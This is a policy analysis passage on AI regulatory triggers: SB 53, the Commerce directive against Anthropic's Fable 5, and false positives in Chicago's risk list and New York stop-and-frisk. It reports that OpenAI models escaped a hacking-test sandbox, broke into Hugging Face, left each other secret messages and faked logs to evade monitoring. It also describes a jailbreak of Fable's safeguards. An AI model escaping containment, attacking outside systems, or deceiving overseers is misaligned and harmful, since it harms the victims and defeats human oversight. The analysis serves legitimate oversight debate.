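Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that he had skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20, with the petition still pending, Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's decision (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Unless a higher court changes one of the rulings, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain but can't enforce the boycott or the government-wide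 ban.

### Limits on singling out a company

Developer identity is harder to game than compute or a test score. A developer can lower its FLOP count by training a smaller model, but it can't easily halve its research budget or replace its owners, and it can't change the fact that officials have named it.

A trigger based on developer identity is also easier to abuse. An official who lowered a compute threshold to hurt one developer would burden its rivals too, and they would all complain. Justice Robert Jackson argued in *Railway Express Agency v. New York* (1949) that the best protection against arbitrary government is to make officials impose the same rules on everyone. A finding against a single company has no such check, and rivals may profit from it. It is also hard for a developer to prove that it can be trusted. Lin read the government's filings as conceding that Anthropic could not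 have avoided the sanctions even by accepting the department's terms on the last day. Once officials have singled out a company, people may doubt their motives in later decisions. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports such doubts about the June export-control order against Anthropic's models, though the administration's allies denied any connection.

The Constitution bars Congress and the states from passing a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial, but they may name a company for protective reasons. In 2017 Congress banned federal agencies from using products made by Kaspersky, a Russian security company. The D.C. Circuit upheld the ban in 2018 because its purpose was to protect government networks, not to punish. A law that named an AI developer would be more likely to survive a challenge if it covered only government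 systems and Congress had evidence of a particular risk. Size thresholds seldom raise this issue because any company can grow into them, but a legislature could draw one so narrowly that it covered only one firm.

The ban on bills of attainder applies to legislatures, so a company that executive officials have singled out has to rely mainly on the First Amendment, due process and the limits in the statute those officials used. A company is entitled to due process when the government both damages its reputation and takes away a legal benefit, such as the right to compete for contracts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California notes that the D.C. Circuit applied this rule in August 2026 to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The D.C. Circuit held that, without a specific reason for urgency, officials should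 have warned Hesai, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing before listing it. The D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the Pentagon but left Hesai on the list in the meantime.

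## Combined conditions and the incidents California's law missed

Compute, capability and developer identity produce different errors when used as triggers, so a legislature may want to combine them. The errors of a combined trigger depend on whether it joins its conditions with "and" or "or". Suppose 10 of 200 models are dangerous, and there are two possible conditions: training compute above 10^26 FLOP and developer revenue above $500 million.

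| | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^26 | 4 dangerous, 16 harmless | 2 dangerous, 14 harmless |
| Compute below 10^26 | 3 dangerous, 31 harmless | 1 dangerous, 129 harmless |

A law that requires both conditions covers only the 20 models in the top left cell. Its predictive value is 20 percent, but it misses six dangerous models. A law that accepts either condition misses only one dangerous model but covers 61 harmless ones, so its predictive value is about 13 percent. A law that uses the compute condition alone misses four dangerous models and covers 30 harmless ones.

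Adding an "and" condition can reduce false positives but never increase them, and can increase false negatives but never reduce them. An "or" condition does the reverse. But an "and" condition doesn't always make a trigger more accurate. The revenue condition helps in the example because it removes nearly half of the harmless models above the compute line and only a third of the dangerous ones. If revenue were unrelated to danger, the condition would remove the same share of both, and the law would cover fewer models without distinguishing dangerous models from harmless ones any better.

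A trigger that requires many conditions to hold at once misses many dangerous cases. If each of four independent conditions holds in 80 percent of dangerous cases, all four hold in only 41 percent.

California mostly required all of its conditions to be met, whereas the European rule is closer to requiring any one of them, since the Commission can also designate models below the compute threshold. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the California bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists some of the grounds for doing so, such as benchmark results and having at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to models below the threshold.

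### SB 53, condition by condition

The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), first sets a compute threshold. The threshold for a general-purpose model to count as a "frontier model" is 10^26 training operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, even if it never releases the model.

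Revenue comes next. The $500 million line, which counts affiliates' revenue too, determines only who has the heavier duties. Every frontier developer has to report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models. Any of these four events counts as one:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (its trained parameters) without permission, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
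- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception.

Any one event on the list is enough to satisfy the rule, provided all of that event's conditions are met. Three of the four events require actual harm, and harm from a catastrophic risk must be on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

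The last condition, the stage of a model's life, varies by duty. A transparency report is due only when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available for outsiders to use. Giving outside testers access doesn't count as deployment. Large developers must assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models and send summaries to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. Incident reports must state whether the incident involved internal use, so an incident can be reportable before a model's release. But no provision specifically requires developers to monitor models during training or testing.

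### How the bill became narrower

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. SB 1047 also had a combined trigger, covering models that used 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required safety protocols before training, a way to shut a model down, and outside audits, and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board could have changed which models the bill covered.

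Newsom argued in his veto message, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that the bill would regulate both too little and too much. He wrote that it could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading.

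SB 53 dealt with the second complaint much better than the first. It relies mainly on disclosure, so a false positive burdens a developer far less than it would have under SB 1047. But it kept the same compute cut-off and does nothing about the small, specialized models Newsom had warned about.

Amendments in September 2025 narrowed the bill further "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee. They removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and excluded models below the compute threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. The change that mattered most for later events limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm".

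Two industry groups opposed the bill outright, and three more, including the trade association TechNet, opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported it. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. In its findings, the legislature gave the more principled reason that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The committee similarly said the two tiers were meant to put the stricter duties on developers with more resources. Governor Newsom's office (2025) said when he signed the bill that it would protect the public while continuing to encourage innovation.

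Committee staff anticipated some of the gaps, writing that more efficient training might lower the compute needed for a dangerous model and that the most serious risks might appear well before release. The bill addressed these concerns with yearly recommendations to the legislature and confidential summaries of internal risks.

### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July 2026, after two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, left the environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on August 10, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions over about four days.

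Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified at the hearing that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He didn't specify which threshold. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, listed compute, spending, injury or death to 50 people, and $1 billion in damage as possibilities. Snow replied that his office was still evaluating the thresholds. OpenAI's witness wouldn't give a legal classification of the incident until the company finished its investigation.

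In a later written statement to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the office said only that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). These statements show that the state considered the incident outside the law, but the reason has to be found in the statute.

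| Condition | What happened | Did it exclude the incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^26 | Officials gave no figure for either model | Unknown |
| Revenue above $500 million | OpenAI is far above the line, and incident reporting has no revenue condition | No |
| Stage of development | Internal testing, which the incident rules can cover | No |
| Death, injury or catastrophic damage | None reported | Yes, for three of the four kinds of incident |
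| Deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | Some evidence of deception | Debatable |

The clearest reason is the lack of severe harm. The models' conduct was otherwise close to what the legislature had in mind, since the definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. If the same break-in had caused more than $1 billion in damage and the models were above the compute line, OpenAI would have had to report it.

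Deception is the only category that requires no injury or damage. According to Mission Local, the research nonprofit METR found that OpenAI's agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. That sounds a lot like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that reading seems too broad. The exclusion applies only to the deception category and covers evaluations designed to elicit deception, while OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking.

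Officials would have a better argument that the deception didn't show a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. Reasonable people could disagree about that, and METR's findings came out only after Snow had testified.

The compute threshold might also have excluded the incident. Bauer-Kahan said no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. If she meant the compute threshold, she was wrong by CSIS's count, which puts GPT-4.5, released seven months before Newsom signed the law, above 10^26. Training GPT-4.5 would make OpenAI a frontier developer, but the two models in this incident might still not have been frontier models. According to McCandlish, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the threshold, so it isn't safe to assume that OpenAI's were above it.

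Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents soon afterwards. Anthropic's witness at the hearing, Kyla Guru, said that a review of about 141,000 test logs had found three cases in which Claude models got into real organizations' systems. She said one of the models was not a frontier model and asked whether the compute threshold should be lower. If she was using "frontier" in the law's sense, compute alone would have put that model's part in the incidents outside the law, however much harm it did.

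Whether the Hugging Face incident was a false negative depends on what the law is meant to detect. If it is meant to detect catastrophes, it correctly excluded a break-in that injured nobody. But the legislature wrote that incident reporting would let the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge, and two models attacking another company without human direction is good evidence of such a capability. By that standard the law missed the kind of warning it was supposed to collect, and reporting that is required only after injury or major damage is barely preemptive.

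Short reports take little effort, so the reporting duty can tolerate many false positives, even though the Office of Emergency Services is reasonably worried about receiving too many trivial reports. The legislature could also have excluded most trivial cases without making harm a condition for reporting, for example by covering only incidents in which a model enters an outside organization's systems without permission.

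### Proposals to widen the law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company defined these incidents as conduct that "could" get past an outside party's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in even if no one was hurt. But the request concerns frontier models, so it would leave the compute threshold in place and could still miss incidents like the one Guru described.

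OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, and its change of position drew some suspicion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported the concern that new rules would burden competitors less able to absorb the cost. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The objection has some force for a start-up that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, but companies below that threshold would have no new duties. Lawmakers could protect such a start-up by limiting the monitoring duty to large developers.

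Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because there were "multiple state pathways to trigger the bill", meaning it had more "or" conditions. The committee's summary of SB 1047 partly supports him, because the bill's penalties extended to theft and to imminent risks to public safety. But its trigger also started at 10^26 FLOP, so if the two models were below that threshold, SB 1047 might not have covered them either.

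A law that covered the incident would not necessarily have prevented it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argued that SB 1047 would have led to mandatory audits and required companies to take further measures against a loss of control. Snow testified that OpenAI had noticed similar behavior in the weeks before the break-in, so there might have been evidence for an auditor to find. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", although only the legislature can change its definitions.

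California has meanwhile turned to liability. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

Defenders of the narrow law see it as a way to gather evidence for later rules. Ziosi and colleagues, writing after the incidents, called it "a critical first step", while acknowledging that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One member of the writing group has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and one of the report's advisers now works at OpenAI. Their argument is still sensible for a law that took effect only in January, when experts disagreed about how likely severe harm was.

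But SB 53 produced little of the public evidence about that summer's incidents. Snow acknowledged that this evidence came from voluntary disclosures. When Bauer-Kahan asked whether the state's reporting portal had received anything, he described cooperation with OpenAI and Anthropic and didn't mention any reports. Voluntary disclosure also lets the company set the terms. OpenAI limited its outside investigators to an 18-day period, and they agreed not to examine how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. If a narrow law is meant to gather evidence, its incident reporting requirement should have the fewest "and" conditions.

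## What a trigger sets off, from paperwork to withdrawal

One of the mildest things a trigger can set off is an incident report to a state office. Stronger consequences include outside testing and a late or limited release. At the extreme, a Commerce Department directive in June 2026 led Anthropic to disable two models three days after releasing them.

| Consequence | Example | Rough direct cost | How easily officials can undo it |
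|---|---|---|---|
| Filing and publication | California's safety frameworks and incident reports | $2 million a year for a large developer | Easily, though published information stays public |
| Outside testing | Government tests of GPT-5.6 | $2 million to $3 million per model | Easily, though testers keep what they have learned |
| Delayed or limited release | GPT-5.6, 13 days | $36 million for each $1 billion of yearly sales the model would bring in | They can clear the release at any time, but can't give back the delay |
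| Withdrawal | Fable 5, about 19 days | $52 million for each $1 billion of yearly sales the model was bringing in | Access can return within a day, but some customers may not |

The first two costs are calculated from assumed prices. The filing cost is based on an assumed five full-time employees at $400,000 each. That total of $2 million would be 0.4 percent of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold.

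Developers' own testing is the best guide to what testing would cost. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an older Nvidia chip to search for ways around the model's safeguards. At $1.50 an hour, that comes to about $1 million. Anthropic reported that its staff, government testers and private firms spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and 5,000 hours at $300 an hour would add $1.5 million. Testing could also do harm that officials can't reverse. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that government systems holding sensitive details about many models could attract attackers.

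The last two figures spread sales evenly over the year. They probably overstate lost sales, because customers could still use the company's older models, but they leave out customers' interrupted work and any lasting loss of trust.

### From the June order to the August framework

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), on advanced AI, on June 2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".

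The order sets no date for public release, although news reports often described the 30 days as the period before it. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the government and a developer could agree to keep a model among selected partners indefinitely. An earlier draft allowed 90 days of review, according to the Brennan Center. The center also asked what would happen if the 30 days ran out while the government and the developer still disagreed about a model's safety.

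Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This disclaimer doesn't stop officials from using powers they already have under other laws.

The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. On June 9, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times before the release and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

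On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The next day, officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. According to the Anthropic source, the company was told in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

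A formal letter followed at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a U.S. official said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Amodei that night that taking the models offline was the goal.

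Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, found the company's first changes inadequate and asked for more. On June 26, Commerce let a set of American organizations use Mythos again.

On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Bloomberg put the number at 20, according to The Stack. OpenAI complied but objected to making this kind of process the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders.

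Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on June 30, and the company restored access on July 1. After further testing by CAISI, the government cleared GPT-5.6 for a public launch on July 9.

A restriction on release does not limit a developer's own use of a model. Delaying customer access to GPT-5.6 Sol for longer would not have prevented that month's break-in at Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI's testing environment.

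The White House finished the voluntary framework in early August and reviewed it with several large technology companies, but decided not to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry still didn't know which models it covered, what the thresholds were, or who the trusted partners would be. Axios (2026) noted in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* that the June order classifies the cyber tests and threshold, but not the framework. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it allowed developers to share models with other governments.

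According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework doesn't restrict open models once developers have released them. Such a restriction would be hard to enforce anyway, since officials can order a company to switch off a model on its own servers but can't retrieve the copies that people have downloaded.

### What set off the directive

No published test or cut-off led to the June 12 directive. Amazon's report seems to have started the process, and at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that the directive "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had evaluated the risks itself.

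An administration official gave Axios something closer to a rule. The official said other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass "the bar that Mythos set", and that anything at or above that level would have to go through the administration. The GPT-5.6 request is consistent with this bar. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos, on a test of hacking skill, although Sol was below the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework.

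These accounts suggest a trigger that required both a model at the level of Mythos and a reported way around its safeguards. Nearly every model would meet the second condition. Anthropic suspects that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases. Capability must therefore have mostly determined which models were restricted. But capability alone can't explain the timing, since the government knew about Fable beforehand and let the release go ahead.

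Anthropic's attitude may have been a third condition. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the directive "would have never happened" if the company had taken the report seriously and either fixed the problem or paused access. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to act. If the administration's source is right, whether a developer faced a directive depended partly on how it behaved on the phone, which no other company could have measured in advance.

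The government was also fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's supply-chain designations. According to Tom's Hardware, Trump adviser David Sacks wrote that anyone who connected the two disputes was wrong. Without a published standard, outsiders can't test his claim by checking whether officials would have treated another company's model the same way.

### Whether the restriction was a mistake

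The letter cited national security without explaining the threat. Fortune (2026) reported that officials maintained the jailbreak unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an Axios report in which an official said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defenses. The need to strengthen defenses is a better reason for a delay than for a permanent ban, and it doesn't depend on how serious this jailbreak was.

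In Amazon's report, Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do the same. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders supported it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Other cybersecurity experts wrote an open letter arguing that leading models from other companies had the same problem. Kessler described the government's assessment as independent but gave the committee no results from it.

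The directive was probably a false positive as a response to this jailbreak, because attackers could get the same help from other models. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) nonetheless thought the government's finding of an unacceptable risk had a factual basis, given the models' reported offensive capabilities. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only safeguards keep Fable's users from using the same abilities, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behavior.

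Whether a withdrawal was justified depends on how likely that was in those weeks. If withdrawing the models cost everyone affected a total of $500 million, and a universal jailbreak would have let attackers do $10 billion of damage before Anthropic could stop them, the probability of such a jailbreak would have to be about 5 percent to justify the withdrawal. By June 30 nobody had found one despite extensive testing, which suggests the probability for those weeks was lower, though nobody can say by how much. Classified evidence could change the answer. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that officials suspected Chinese access to Mythos, but the basis for the suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

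The models returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic's classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. If the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic believes, the government's directive was one large false positive that led to many small ones, which continued after the directive ended.

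Overcautious safeguards can harm defenders too. In a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), five senators wrote that the company that OpenAI's models broke into had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models' refusals hindered the work. The senators also feared that sudden restrictions would push customers and allies towards Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after June 12, but this is weak evidence of such a shift, since share prices rise for many reasons. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic also faced the threat of another shutdown as it planned to list its shares.

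### Stopping a release quickly, with or without a law

Some of the directive's sharpest critics agree that the government needs the power to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic has publicly supported such a power, provided that a statute sets out a transparent and fair process. Transformer argued that private companies should not decide alone what risks society bears. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, conceded that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

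Speed is the best argument for what Commerce did. Attackers can start using a hosted model within minutes of its release, while Congress might take months or years to pass a law. The directive took effect within hours, and officials tested the models while it was in force, then lifted it after 18 days. This resembled the temporary hold that Sunstein's option argument supports, although no one has described an end date in the letter.

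The legal basis was much weaker. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for a particular kind of export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it odd that the letter restricted foreigners from every country under a rule about military-intelligence users from specific countries, including Russia and China.

It also doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user receives the model's answers but not its weights, and under the Commerce Department's 2016 rule, potential access to a technology did not by itself count as releasing it. Commerce could reply that a foreign company can still copy a model's abilities through distillation. But its rules exempt compiled software from the restriction on sharing with foreigners inside the United States, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original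 code from it. A customer of Anthropic sued on June 23, but Commerce lifted the requirement a week later, so a court may never decide the question.

Kessler said such letters don't necessarily go through the review by other departments that license applications do. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

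Dean Ball, who co-wrote the case for regulating AI firms instead of models, argued on June 26 that the voluntary program was involuntary licensing. His essay, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), adds that nobody knew the requirements, apparently not even the administration. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, called the program an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

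"Licensing" is slightly too strong a word for the arrangement as a whole, because a developer can still release a model without asking permission, and the government then has to decide whether to act. But the difference is small when the government can remove the model the same day. When asked how officials could make the next company cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. OpenAI accepted a limited release two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic, so its consent is poor evidence that the program is voluntary.

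Secrecy makes errors both worse and harder to contest. A developer that doesn't know the standard can't strengthen its safeguards to meet it before release, and can only try to stay on good terms with officials. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could use that dependence to favor a company in which the president's family had invested, or to demand changes in what models say about politics. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but under a secret framework the public might never find out.

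To make the standard more predictable, Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simpler screen, based on compute or capability, so developers know whether they are subject to review. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is more hopeful about the June order than most critics, on the grounds that a government test of dangerous capability could become the basis for a workable mandatory system.

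Officials could also publish how they judge a jailbreak. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first criterion. A scale written by the companies it would apply to needs outside scrutiny, but if it had existed on June 12, the two sides could at least have argued about specific criteria.

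Security concerns give little reason to hide who makes the decision, how long a restriction can last or how a company can appeal. On August 3, the five senators asked the administration to provide this information and identify the legal authority for any future restriction. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

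## False positives in policing and public health

One directive against one company can't show how often such orders are mistaken. Police forces, border agencies and health services have used similar triggers on thousands or millions of people, and researchers have counted many of the errors. Most of the people flagged were harmless or healthy. The public accepts some of these programs anyway, in large part because of what happens to people after a wrong result.

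### Chicago's list

In March 2013 the Chicago police began using a Strategic Subject List of 426 people whom a statistical model rated as likely homicide victims. The model used two counts from arrest records: how many of the people arrested alongside a person had later become homicide victims, and how many victims there were among those people's own co-arrestees. Staff then adjusted the list by hand, so it left out some people with very high scores.

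Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, followed the 426 people on the list for a year. Chicago had 405 homicides in that time, and three of the victims were on the list. People on it were 233 times as likely as the average Chicagoan to die by homicide, but their risk was still only 0.7 percent because homicide is so rare. By a broader measure, 29 of the 426, or 6.8 percent, became shooting victims or were arrested for a shooting. The model's developers later reported that 29 percent of the top 400 people in an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months, which means about seven in ten would still have been false positives.

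District commanders got almost no instructions about what to do with the names, and most told their officers to contact the people listed. Compared with similar people who weren't on the list, those on it were 39 percent more likely to have some recorded interaction with the police. They were no less likely to be shot, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The arrest figure is based on nine arrests, against five in the comparison group, and the study matched people on their records instead of assigning them to the list at random. The police department attributed the difference to officers searching the list for suspects after a shooting, although people had been listed because they seemed likely to be killed.

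Saunders and colleagues concluded that false positives matter little if the follow-up is benign and cheap, but can become "a huge problem" if the follow-up is invasive. In Chicago, the follow-up became more invasive and the list much longer. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), 399,412 people had a score by July 2018. The model scored everyone arrested in the previous four years, including for minor, non-violent offenses, but not gunshot victims whom police had never arrested.

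Police used the scores to refer people to social services, but commanders could also use them to choose targets for tougher prosecution. From 2015, officers wrote scores into arrest reports, which prosecutors could read. Many officers misunderstood the scores. One commander guessed that 95 percent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but 16.3 percent were confirmed members in the department's data. The scores went almost two and a half years without an update. The department ended the program in November 2019.

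### Feedback in enforcement data

Later versions of the Chicago model counted a person's own arrests for violence and weapons, and one version also counted drug arrests. This can create a loop in which a high score draws police attention, that attention leads to more arrests, and the arrests raise the next score even if the person's behavior hasn't changed.

Suppose two men each commit ten minor offenses a year. Police detect one of the first man's offenses and two of the second's, because they watch the second man more closely. A model that counts arrests will rate the second man as twice as dangerous. If police then divide their attention in proportion to the ratings, the two-to-one gap will persist, and each year's data will seem to confirm the ratings. If they instead concentrate on the man with the higher rating, the gap will grow.

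Chicago's model made this worse by treating every arrest as evidence of an offense, including arrests that led to no charge or ended in acquittal. The Chicago Office of Inspector General recommended distinguishing arrests from convictions, but recognized that courts are slow and that waiting for verdicts would delay the scores.

Nobody measured how strong the loop was. Saunders and colleagues found more police contact but no clear increase in arrests overall, and the extra contact didn't explain the additional arrests for shootings. They also suspected that some of the increase in contact came from better recording, since officers who knew that commanders cared about these people may have recorded meetings they would normally have left out. A model trained on such records couldn't distinguish more meetings from more complete recording.

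One partial remedy is to compare how often searches succeed instead of how much they find in total. If police search one neighborhood ten times as often as another and find ten times as many weapons, the totals make the first neighborhood look far more dangerous, but the success rates are equal.

### Stop and frisk in New York

New York has unusually good data on success rates because its police had to fill in a form after every stop. American officers may briefly stop someone they reasonably suspect of a crime, and may frisk the person if they reasonably suspect that the person is armed and dangerous. *Floyd v. City of New York* (Scheindlin, 2013), the federal ruling that found the city's practice unconstitutional, gives the results of 4.4 million stops between January 2004 and June 2012. Officers frisked people in about half of the stops, or 2.3 million, and found a weapon in 1.5 percent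 of those frisks. They took no further action in 88 percent of all stops.

The forms probably made the stops look better than they were. Officers didn't always fill one out, and those who did gave only their own account, often by ticking vague boxes such as "furtive movements". Even so, the judge found that officers made at least 200,000 stops without reasonable suspicion, and thought the true number was probably much higher. Over 80 percent of the people stopped were black or Hispanic.

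Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016), in *Precinct or Prejudice*, estimated how likely an officer was to find a weapon, given only what the officer could have observed before the stop. They trained a statistical model on stops from 2009 and 2010 in which the officer suspected illegal possession of a weapon, then applied it to about 290,000 such stops from the next two years. Officers found a weapon, usually a knife, in 3 percent of the later stops. In 43 percent of all the later stops, the estimated chance of finding one was less than 1 percent.

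The 6 percent of stops with the highest predicted chance of finding a weapon would have recovered half of the weapons, which implies a success rate of about 25 percent, far above the average. Recovering 90 percent of the weapons would have taken 58 percent of the stops. The remaining 42 percent recovered the last tenth of the weapons, with a success rate of about 0.7 percent. As with a cut-off set too low, the average doesn't show how little these last cases add. By the formula for weighing errors, they would be worthwhile only if the benefit of stopping an armed person were about 140 times the harm of stopping an unarmed one.

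The success rates also differed by race: 2.5 percent for black people, 3.6 percent for Hispanic people and 11 percent for white people. Much of the gap came from location, because police stopped people on weaker evidence in high-crime areas and public housing. But Goel and colleagues estimated that the success rate for white people stopped in the same circumstances as black people would still be higher, at 3.8 percent against 2.5. Their model was based only on stops that officers had chosen to make, so it can be used to rank those stops but not to identify who else was carrying a weapon.

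Supporters of stop and frisk could reply that a low success rate is a sign of deterrence, since people who expect a frisk leave their weapons at home. Success rates can't rule this out, but it made no difference to the ruling. Scheindlin wrote that the case was not about whether the practice worked, because the police can't use an unconstitutional method, however effective it is. A constitutional right limits which burdens the state may impose, so a large enough B can't always outweigh C.

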